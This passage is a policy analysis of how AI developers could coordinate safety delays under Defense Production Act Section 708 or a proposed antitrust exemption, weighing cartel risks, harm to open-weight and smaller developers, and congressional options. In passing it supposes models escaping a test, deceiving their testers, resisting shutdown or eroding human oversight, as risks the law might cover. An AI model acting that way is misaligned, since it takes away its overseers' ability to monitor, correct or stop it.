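Developers could profit from a delay without discussing prices. AI models are expensive to train but cheap to run. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that some economists compare them to railroads for this reason, but it rejects the further claim that the industry tends toward a single supplier. Once a developer has paid for training, it keeps most of what customers pay until a better model forces its price down.

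Suppose two developers each do 100 million jobs a month with their current models. They charge $10 a job, and each job costs $2 to run, so each developer makes $800 million a month. Both have better models ready. If both release them, they will compete for each other's customers and the price will fall to $7. With the same running costs, each will then make $500 million a month.

Now suppose they agree to hold the new models back for two months on safety grounds. Each makes $600 million more than it otherwise would have. Their customers pay $1.2 billion more in total and use worse models in the meantime. Neither developer would have waited alone, because the other would have released its model and taken customers.

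The extra profit gives developers a reason to exaggerate a danger or let a delay run on. It does not prove bad faith, since a delay that hospitals badly needed would produce the same amount. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in August Bloomberg put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion. At that rate, prices 5% higher over a 60-day delay would bring in roughly an extra half a billion dollars.

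Officials probably could not cap the old models' prices, because under Section 104 the Act does not authorize price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution. Officials could still monitor prices during a delay and ask members to explain any increase.

The example also assumes that customers have no other supplier. Many could use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found an open-weight model only two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a general index, at 30% of the price. If a rival like that charged $3 a job in the example, the two developers could not keep their price at $10 for long. Developers outside an agreement therefore protect customers by limiting what its members can charge, even if they also make a pause less effective.

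### Market shares and rivals' plans

A pause can also preserve the companies' ranking in the market. In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", whose models kept overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). If all the labs pause together, the company that leads at the start will probably still lead at the end, and the company that was about to overtake it will lose the most.

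Members could get a similar result through the choice of tests. If a rival's next model is unusually good at hacking and a member's own model is not, a strict hacking threshold will delay only the rival. The member could defend the threshold with good safety arguments, and might sincerely believe them.

Safety notices could also reveal business plans. Rivals who receive a notice that a model has failed a test learn that the model exists, roughly what it can do, and that its launch will be late. A rival might then cancel a planned price cut. An independent evaluator could reduce this problem by telling the other developers only which test to run and by when. With five members, though, the others could often guess whose model had failed.

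### What the critics say

The harshest critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they offer advice in the Washington Monthly on how to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports a similar charge from Zack Kass, formerly of OpenAI, who calls coordinating on safety "a very hard problem".

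The companies' motives are hard to prove, and their requests have varied over time. Anthropic has said that greater clarity about antitrust law "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards", in a passage quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics. That request is harder to explain as cover for a cartel than the broad exemption the administration called "moat-digging", because clear rules would restrict the companies as well as protect them.

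The antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November panel were more measured. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, which the Justice Department already uses to give its opinion on specific plans. Only one of the quoted experts was open to an exemption, and that expert would have accepted guidance instead.

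Some of the experts' objections apply only weakly to Section 708. They did not want Congress to write a new exemption for AI, partly because technology might soon make it obsolete. Section 708 already exists, and officials would approve each agreement separately and could change it later. Another expert argued that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against other benefits such as safety. Congress largely settled the question of authority when it allowed agreements for national defense. The lack of expertise remains a problem, because antitrust lawyers would have to judge whether a delay should last 14 days or 60.

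The panel's most useful warning was about "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". A safety standard can exclude a competitor even if nobody mentions prices and every meeting has minutes. Officials would find this kind of exclusion much harder to detect than an ordinary cartel.

Others doubt that AI companies could sustain a cartel. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, observes that technology executives are fiercely competitive and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to join such a group. Cartels often collapse because members secretly cheat, but a safety agreement would need testing and notices to catch developers that broke a pause, and these would also catch anyone who broke a cartel. Section 708 would also remove much of the legal risk that normally discourages companies from forming cartels.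 Members' competitive instincts are therefore less reliable protection against a cartel here than in most industries.

### Do the Act's safeguards suit this work?

After officials approve an agreement under section 708, the Attorney General and the FTC chair must monitor whether members keep to its terms, whether it still serves the national defense, and whether it is harming competition. Members must keep minutes, transcripts and other records, and agree in writing to let officials inspect and copy them. A federal employee attends every meeting held to carry out the agreement, and the official in charge must notify Congress of each meeting in advance.

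These safeguards strongly protect against discussion of prices or customers, since executives are unlikely to divide up a market with a government employee in the room. Antitrust enforcers are also paying attention. Assefi, the acting antitrust chief, told Semafor in April that his division discussed AI companies' collaboration and information sharing "every single day".

The rules on meetings and records are less suited to fast technical work. If a model escaped from a test, engineers at several companies might exchange hundreds of messages in an afternoon. Keeping records would be easy, because the engineers could use a shared channel that saved everything. The meeting rules would be harder to apply, since someone might have to decide whether a long exchange counted as a meeting that required advance notice. The agency could reduce the problem by assigning an employee to follow the channel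 and by writing rules for emergencies in advance.

Secrecy weakens the safeguards more seriously. The public can inspect an agreement's records, subject to the same exceptions for secrets that let officials close a drafting meeting. Those exceptions would cover most of what outsiders wanted to know, such as which dangerous tasks a model could perform and why the members chose a particular threshold. Anyone who thinks officials are withholding too much can sue in the federal district court in Washington, where the government has to justify withholding the records and a judge can examine them privately. But a start-up has to suspect that something is wrong before it sues, and the lawsuit could easily take longer than the delay that prompted it.

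Officials may also have full access and still miss a problem because they lack the technical knowledge to recognize it. A lawyer can recognize an agreement on prices in a transcript, but it takes a specialist to notice that a hacking test gives extra weight to the one programming language in which a rival's model excels. The monitors would need technical staff who did not work for any member, and Section 708 does not require them to have any.

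The Attorney General must study whether agreements under the Act are injuring small businesses or strengthening monopolies, and report the results to Congress at least once a year. AI developers can release several generations of models in a year, so they may need closer monitoring than shipping companies do. Officials could require monthly figures on prices, market shares and delayed releases, which would be more useful than a long annual study.

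The power to end an agreement is better suited to a fast-moving industry. Either the Attorney General or the official who runs the agreement can terminate or change it at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC chair. Members immediately lose protection for anything they do afterward. If a delay had become an excuse to keep prices high, officials could end the agreement that day.

However, terminating an agreement does not remove members' protection for what they have already done. If customers overpaid for two months under an approved delay and then sued, members could still raise the antitrust defense. Termination would not revive a start-up that closed during those months. Officials might also hesitate to terminate an agreement, since ending a pause suddenly could lead every member to resume work on a dangerous model at once. A gradual end would be safer but would keep the restriction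 in place longer.

### What happens to smaller developers?

Companies outside an agreement have no vote on its terms and no antitrust defense for arrangements of their own. A start-up that decides by itself to follow the members' safety rules doesn't need that defense, because it has not agreed on anything with a competitor. But if it promises a member over the phone that it will also hold back a model, it probably bears the full antitrust risk.

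A pause does not necessarily harm developers outside the agreement, since they can keep working while the leaders wait and may win some of the leaders' customers. They are in more danger from the standards that members write and the information that members keep to themselves.

A standard that binds only the members can still affect developers outside the agreement. Banks might refuse to buy models that had not passed the members' tests, and insurers might charge more to cover them. A member that sells cloud services could decline to host outsiders' models. If the members agreed to refuse such business, that would be a boycott, which officials should never approve as part of a safety plan. Customers could have much the same effect without any agreement by copying the big companies' rules.

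Members of a group can benefit from information that others lack. Anthropic, for example, gave early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, a consortium of more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the group could break antitrust law even though its purpose is defensive.

Singh points out that Google can use Mythos to secure its browser, while makers of competing browsers may have to wait. Their browsers could be more vulnerable than Google's when a model that good at hacking becomes public. The security company CrowdStrike was in the group, but smaller security firms were not. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also missing, and it was unclear how anyone had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. Singh fears the group's best practices could become industry standards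 that keep other companies out.

Singh would have the Justice Department set conditions through a business review letter. Members could use the model only to make their systems more secure, not to improve their commercial products, and could exchange only information about security risks. The letter could also limit how long they had exclusive access. Officials could write the same conditions into a Section 708 agreement, which would give members a stronger incentive to comply than a letter does, because a member that broke the conditions would risk losing its antitrust defense.

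The cost of testing is another worry. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's safety proposals to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics, which they could make so expensive that generics never reached the market. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, similarly accuses Amodei of using fear to get rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Kahn reports that Sacks thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" and says Amodei thinks it is "too powerful to distribute".

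Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow the largest companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn thinks critics exaggerate the danger of safety rules, and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food regulation. But Kahn admits that large chains probably find it easier to comply.

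Amodei's exemptions work well for a small company that stays small. They help less when a start-up is about to catch up, because it loses its exemption just as it becomes a serious competitor. It then has to meet a standard that its rivals designed around their own staff and methods. The restaurant comparison is also imperfect because the city, rather than a large chain like McDonald's, writes the health code.

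### Why open-weight developers could not keep some promises

Open-weight developers have the further problem that they cannot recall a model once they have released it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model, pass copies to others, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private can switch off access to the model.

An open-weight developer could not promise to withdraw a model that later failed a test. It could not block a user whom another developer had identified as a probable terrorist, because that user might be running the model on a private computer. If researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, the developer could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it. It would also have trouble giving a model only to hospitals and utilities while the public waited, since one leaked copy would end the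 restriction.

An open-weight developer could not keep a promise to recall a model after release, but it could keep other promises as well as its rivals. It could test a model before release, withhold the weights until a software maker had fixed a flaw, or delay a training run. An agreement could therefore ask open-weight developers for more testing before release instead of a promise to recall the model.

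Some unequal treatment would be fair, because nobody can reverse an open-weight release, which makes it riskier and justifies more caution beforehand. But the largest closed developers also have a commercial reason to want open-weight models off the market. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They say it would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins" if such models stayed close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They also report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes twice as much text a day as OpenAI's service for software developers did at the end of March.

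Officials should ask what danger each term of an agreement addresses. A rule that every developer must be able to recall its models amounts to a ban on open weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to adopt one. Competing developers should not be able to impose one through a private agreement that the public has barely discussed.

### How outsiders could blunt a pause

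A delay loses most of its value once an outsider releases an equally dangerous open-weight model, and Chinese developers, whom an American agreement would not bind, make some of the best ones. How soon that would happen depends on how far behind the outsiders are, and estimates of that gap vary with what is measured. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a gap of about 4.4 months. In hacking, the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI.

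The last column below shows roughly how much time defenders would still have between the end of a 60-day delay and open-weight models catching up, if the gap stayed the same.

| What the comparison measures | Open-weight gap | Time left after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| General score, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 93 days | About a month |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months | More than two months |
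| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | 6–7 months | Four to five months |

A 60-day delay to let hospitals patch their software therefore still makes sense, especially since the gap in hacking is the longest of the three. A year-long delay does not, because attackers would have a comparable model about halfway through, and the American developers would then be withholding theirs mainly from paying customers.

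The gap would probably change during a pause. It might grow if Chinese developers depend on distillation, because they cannot train on the outputs of a model that nobody has released. It would shrink if American developers stopped training while Chinese developers continued. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If that continued, a delay that was useful in 2026 could be too long in 2027. Officials should check the gap again before renewing any delay.

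A long pause would also send business to developers outside the agreement. Sacks makes this argument against any agency that tests models before release, saying it would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". The argument is strong against a year-long pause but much weaker against a program for sharing warnings, which would not hold back any American product.

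Members might respond by asking the government to restrict the outsiders too. On 27 July, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help China build powerful open-weight models, but did not support a complete ban (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). There may be good security reasons for such controls, but they would also remove cheap competitors while members were holding back their own products. Officials should therefore decide on the controls separately and not offer them as a reward for joining.

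### Must the members represent the industry?

Section 708(h)(10) of the Act gives outsiders some protection. Under it, an agency's rules must require that an agreement's participants "be reasonably representative of the appropriate industry or segment of such industry". Members that break the rules can lose the antitrust defense, so a start-up with a good case that the membership was unrepresentative might persuade a court to reject the defense.

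The requirement is not very demanding, however, because participants need only be "reasonably" representative and no company has a right to join. Most of the dispute would be about how to define "segment". Five large companies with closed models do not represent AI developers in general, but they might be the whole segment if it is defined as developers whose models can attack power grids.

Officials should define the segment by the danger the agreement addresses. For an agreement about hacking, the segment would include any developer whose model had reached a stated level in government tests, or was likely to reach it soon, whether or not the developer published its weights. Officials should not limit the segment to closed-model developers, because a model's danger to hospitals does not depend on its maker's business model.

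If Meta refused to join, the other leading developers could still be reasonably representative in number, but they would leave out an important view about how to make AI safe. Axios reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as a protection against control by a few companies and governments. Officials cannot force a company to join a voluntary agreement, but they could ask Meta to comment, and they could then explain publicly how they had dealt with its objections.

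Section 708 has no provision on foreign developers. A Chinese company would be an awkward member of an agreement whose members discussed threats to American power stations, and officials would have little ability to check what it did in China. Leaving it out probably would not make the membership unrepresentative, but the officials who approved the agreement would have to take the company's products into account.

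### Can outsiders make themselves heard?

While officials are developing an agreement, companies that are not members can submit written evidence and opinions. They can usually attend the drafting meetings too, but officials decide whether to let them speak.

The U.S. Congress gave the public stronger rights over an agency's general rules for making agreements than over the agreements themselves. Under Section 709, the agency normally has to allow at least 30 days for comments on the rules and publish written responses. Section 708 does not clearly require either for an agreement. A start-up with no Washington office might have only the seven days' notice of a drafting meeting to understand a technical proposal and explain why it would be ruinous.

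Secrecy also makes comments less useful, because developers cannot say whether a threshold is fair if officials will not reveal the test. Officials could publish sample questions or let outside developers run the test confidentially on their own models. They could also set up an advisory committee for the agreement, and Section 708 would require it to include representatives of the public. Outsiders would not get a vote, but some could join the discussion before the members had settled everything.

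Officials also invite comments early, but the most harmful changes might come later. If a named official can adjust a test as models improve, a small revision could exclude a competitor without new notice. Urgent revisions should take effect immediately but expire after perhaps 30 days unless officials have invited comments on them.

### When a small membership makes sense

Some agreements could reasonably be kept small. If only four companies can build a model that designs pathogens, including a fifth adds nothing to a delay and creates another way for the details to leak. A small group can also act faster. The leaders' main difficulty is that none of them can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios, and an agreement among them addresses that directly. It may also help competition a little, since smaller companies can catch up while the leaders wait.

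The argument works for restrictions and dangerous secrets, but not for most of the benefits of cooperation. A small company can use a warning about a new hacking method as well as Google can, and if it never hears the warning, its customers are at risk too. Singh mentions plans for a center, supervised by the Department of Homeland Security, where AI companies and infrastructure operators would exchange information about threats. Members could send their warnings there after removing anything that would help an attacker.

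The best membership rule would therefore require delays only from developers whose models reached a published level of danger, but give every responsible developer the warnings, fixes and safety tests it needed at little or no cost. Any developer whose models reached that level could join on the same terms as the founders, and one approaching it could observe first.

A government evaluator should set the threshold for passing the tests, with advice from people who do not work for any member, so that the members do not control the tests. Open-weight and closed developers should both have to show that the danger is low, but the evaluator should accept different ways of showing it. An open-weight developer might pass by showing that its model never learned to do the dangerous task, while a closed developer might rely on monitoring its users.

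Finally, the agreement should forbid members to punish a company for not joining, such as by denying it computing power, customers or investment. Felstead, who supports a narrow legal route for safety coordination, wants conditions that stop it from becoming "cover for ordinary collusion". This ban would be one of the easiest conditions to write. If a member objected to it, officials would have good reason to look more closely at why that member wanted the agreement.

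## Would Congress have to change the law?

Developers could share warnings under Section 708, or test one another's models for hacking and weapons risks, without Congress changing the law. Congress would need to change it to protect a general slowdown or most agreements about losing control of AI. Even the narrower agreements depend on Congress continuing to renew the Act's definition of national defense, which was due to expire on 11 December 2026.

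In June 2026, two members of the House filed competing amendments to the annual defense authorization bill. One would have renewed and revised the Defense Production Act. The other would have given AI developers a separate antitrust exemption, so that their protection would not depend on whether AI safety counts as national defense. Neither appeared to have become law by early December.

### What is in force

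Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress moved that date to 11 December in a stopgap funding law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027. This amendment, of 2 September, changed only the date and left the definition of national defense as it was. As of 5 December, Congress did not appear to have extended the Defense Production Act further.

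Short extensions are normal for this Act. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The latest extension passed easily. Smith (2026), in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, reports that the stopgap passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48.

When an extension of the Defense Production Act is part of a funding bill, a fight over spending can let the Act lapse even if nobody objects to the Act. It lapsed in October and November 2025, during a government shutdown. The American Public Power Association notes that the 11 December deadline comes only a week before this Congress is scheduled to adjourn. That leaves time for another short extension but not much else.

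### What a lapse would do to Section 708

The sunset clause exempts only Sections 707, 708 and 721 of Title VII. The definition of "antitrust laws" is in Section 708, so it would survive a lapse, but the definitions of "national defense", "homeland security" and "critical infrastructure" are in Section 702, which would expire.

During a lapse, officials could still approve agreements that "help provide for the national defense", but no provision in force would define "national defense". A judge might read the term more broadly than its ordinary, mainly military meaning, because the Act's declaration of policy, which is outside the titles that expire, refers to terrorism, disasters and critical infrastructure. The judge could also treat the expired definition as evidence of what Congress meant, since it would be odd for a permanent power to narrow whenever a late spending bill let the definition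 lapse.

These are reasonable arguments, but a company's lawyers would prefer not to depend on them. Shipping companies that carry military cargo would be safe under almost any reading, but AI developers who agreed to protect hospitals from hackers would be relying on the parts of the definition that had expired.

An agreement approved before the lapse would carry less legal risk than one approved or renewed during it. Officials would have made their findings while the definition was in force, and the antitrust defense depends on that approval and on whether the company kept to the agreement's terms. Congress might later renew the Act retroactively, as it did in 1991, but developers could not count on that, so they would do better to wait for renewal before signing.

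Past lapses offer little guidance. The Justice Department approved the nuclear fuel agreement in December 2025, after that autumn's lapse ended, so the approval does not show whether officials could manage without the definition.

### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

The main bill to renew the Act, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the expiring parts until 30 September 2031. It would not add Section 702 to the list of sections exempt from expiration, so the mismatch between a permanent power and a temporary definition would return in 2031.

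The bill would add public health to the definition of national defense in two places. The definition would cover emergency preparedness activities conducted "pursuant to" either Title VI of the Stafford Act or Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the health secretary declare public health emergencies. It would also cover "public health emergency preparedness and response activities", even if they weren't part of a program under a particular statute.

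That second addition would help with one kind of AI agreement. Suppose developers fear that a model could lead a careless university laboratory to create a dangerous pathogen. The homeland security part of the definition fits badly because no terrorist is involved, and the emergency preparedness part probably requires a program under Title VI. With the new wording, developers could say they were preparing for a public health emergency. They would still have to actually prepare, for example by giving health officials time to improve screening for the pathogen. The change would not help with agreements about hacking or models that resist being switched off.

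The bill would also let the President use the priority powers under Title I only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that the President had declared, or a public health emergency that the health secretary had determined to exist. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict how presidents use Title I. The condition would not apply to voluntary agreements under Section 708. If anything, it would strengthen the case that these agreements need no declared emergency, because Congress would have put that requirement in Title I and left it out of Section 708.

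The bill mentions AI only as one of several technologies, including biotechnology and semiconductors, that a new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology would consider. The subcommittee would belong to the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of officials who coordinate use of the Act. It would study how new technologies affect activities essential to national defense, and how agencies and industries could use them to become more efficient and fill gaps in supply chains. That study could include harmful effects. But the version Representative Davidson filed, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), requires a report to Congress only on the useful applications.

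The bill does not mention AI safety. If it passed, opponents of a broad reading could argue that Congress considered both AI and the definition of national defense in 2026 and chose to add only public health. This argument would be somewhat stronger than the same argument from the Act's earlier amendments, most of which predate concern about frontier AI. It would still not be very strong, because the bill is mainly about supply, finance and minerals, and a legislator could easily have voted for it without thinking about AI safety.

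### How the bill would change Section 708

Davidson's version would renumber Section 708 as Section 308 and make several edits to it. Most only tidy the text, but two would make agreements easier to start.

One edit would delete the ten-day minimum for consulting the Attorney General and the FTC before approaching companies, but keep the consultation.

The other edit would delete the paragraphs of Section 708 on drafting an agreement, including the requirements on notice, public participation and the presence of antitrust officials. FEMA's existing rules contain similar requirements, so these protections would not disappear at once. But the amendment would also require the President to issue regulations under the Act within 360 days, and officials who rewrote the rules on agreements would no longer have to include them.

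This would let AI developers reach an agreement faster and discuss dangerous capabilities more privately, but a start-up might not hear about a release threshold until it was final. The amendment would reduce that problem only slightly, by requiring a website that describes each voluntary agreement and identifies its members, to the extent that the Committee finds appropriate.

Another provision would send any "civil action challenging an action taken under this Act" to the federal appeals court in Washington. That wording implies that people can challenge what officials do under the Act, which would help an outside company that wanted to overturn an approval. Developers might also argue that a customer's antitrust suit over an approved pause challenges an action under the Act and so belongs in that court. That argument would probably fail, because appeals courts do not hold jury trials and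 a judge would need much clearer language from Congress to conclude that it had moved treble-damages cases there.

The House Committee on Financial Services approved H.R. 7688 in April by 41 votes to none, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. In June, Davidson also filed the bill's text as an amendment to the defense authorization bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it nearly every year. The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It is unclear whether that version included the amendment. Three weeks later, the Congressional Research Service still described H.R. 7688 as a proposal. If Congress does not pass H.R. 7688 before the current term ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

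### Latta's antitrust exemption

Two days after the date on Davidson's text, Representative Latta, another Ohio Republican, proposed addressing AI directly. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have exempted two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law.

- Companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed AI security risk, in good faith and only in order to deal with that risk.
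- They could also exchange information or assistance to coordinate delays or other limits on developing, training, testing or releasing AI. Before doing so, they would have to give the Attorney General and the FTC written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

The list of risks covers almost everything that is hard to fit into the Defense Production Act's definition. It includes substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to "oversee, evaluate, monitor, control, contain" or shut it down, including through deception. AI that improves itself counts if the self-improvement creates a reasonable risk of any of these harms. The list also covers theft of a model's weights and some forms of distillation.

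A model that deceived its testers but was poor at hacking would therefore qualify without any argument about terrorism, power grids or FEMA programs. On its face, the amendment would also cover an open-ended slowdown of self-improving AI, because it sets no time limit.

However, the exemption for delays may not cover a binding promise to stop training. It protects companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, and a plaintiff could argue that this covers only the discussion. Developers would reply that the notice has to describe the "proposed restriction", which would make little sense if the restriction remained illegal. They have the better argument about what Latta intended, but courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or to carry out" such a delay.

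The amendment also rules out price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of price information, but only for the first kind of cooperation. For coordinated delays, the main protection against a disguised cartel is the requirement that reducing the risk be the exclusive purpose. Under the amendment's definition, no more than "an insubstantial part" of the use of the information or assistance can serve another purpose.

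### The attempt in the Senate

It is unclear whether the House voted on Latta's amendment, but the bipartisan bill that members of both chambers introduced in July would do much the same thing.

Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, days after Amodei asked for a waiver, that senators "had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies" in the annual defense legislation, although the article's headline was *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. No such exemption appeared to have become law by early December.

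Prospects for a separate AI law were also poor. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill before the November election. The defense bill remained the more promising option, but other industries besides AI developers wanted provisions in it. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks and utilities were asking Congress in November to use the bill to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act through 2035.

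That law also matters to the exemption, because Latta takes the definition of "antitrust laws" from it. It too expires on 11 December, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) had proposed in August. This problem is less serious than the one facing Section 708, because when Congress borrows a definition from a specific section of another law, courts usually treat the borrowed words as fixed at that moment. A later lapse would therefore probably not matter.

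### The two routes compared

Consider again the developers who want to hold back hacking models until hospitals and utilities have patched their software.

Under Section 708, the developers need officials to make all three findings first, which could take months even with the President's support, as it did for the nuclear fuel agreement. Latta's amendment would instead have them send a letter to the Attorney General and the FTC. It requires no waiting period or approval, so they could start the delay the same day. Officials who objected would have to ask a court for an injunction.

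The public would also learn much less under the amendment than under Section 708, which requires officials to publish their findings and make the agreement available, except for its secrets. The amendment would keep the developers' notice from the public entirely, so a small competitor might not learn that its largest rivals had agreed to delay their models, or why.

Once somebody sues, however, Section 708 protects developers better than Latta's amendment would. Suppose a customer obtains an email in which a developer's executive welcomes the delay because it will keep prices up. Under the amendment, the developer would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk. The email would seriously weaken that defense, and a judge might well need a trial to decide what the executives wanted. Under Section 708, the developer would have to prove that officials approved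 the agreement and that it followed the rules. The email would matter mainly if the customer could show that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. The amendment would make AI developers satisfy a good faith requirement like the one Congress dropped from Section 708 in 1991.

The amendment's protection is also easier to lose than Section 708's. It provides no exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC "determines" that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The text does not make clear whether such a determination would also remove protection for past conduct, which members keep if officials end an agreement under Section 708. The current FTC chair is suspicious of such exemptions, so developers would have to take the risk of losing protection seriously.

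| | Section 708 | Latta's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of coverage | Good for hacking and bioterrorism; doubtful for loss of control | Names all of these, though it may not protect a binding delay |
| Government control | Officials must approve and supervise the agreement | Notice only for delays; officials can seek an injunction |
| Burden of proof | Company proves approval and compliance; opponent proves unlawful purpose | Company proves good faith and exclusive purpose |
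| If officials change their minds | Protection ends for later conduct only | Protection ends, possibly for past conduct too |

The amendment is more convenient for sharing warnings, since companies could talk without waiting for a federal employee to join them. For a long delay, a cautious general counsel might prefer Section 708 even though it is slower, because it is much easier to show a jury a published approval from the Attorney General than to prove that a company's motive was pure.

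### A smaller change to the Act

Congress could combine the better features of both routes by amending Section 708 itself. Neither Davidson nor Latta proposed this. The new text could be short:

> For purposes of this section, "national defense" includes efforts to prevent or limit a substantial loss of human control over artificial intelligence. An agreement may serve that purpose by delaying development or release.

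The first sentence would remove the main doubt about loss of control, and the second would answer the objection that Section 708 is only for increasing supply. Officials would still have to find that there may be a direct threat and supervise the agreement, and the Attorney General could still reject a pause that went further than necessary. Because both sentences would be in Section 708, they would not expire with the rest of the Act.

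If Congress added AI safety to the general definition in Section 702, it would also expand what the President can do under Title I, which includes making companies accept government orders. Developers might not want that expansion after the Pentagon threatened to use Title I against Anthropic. A definition limited to Section 708 would apply only to agreements that companies choose to join.
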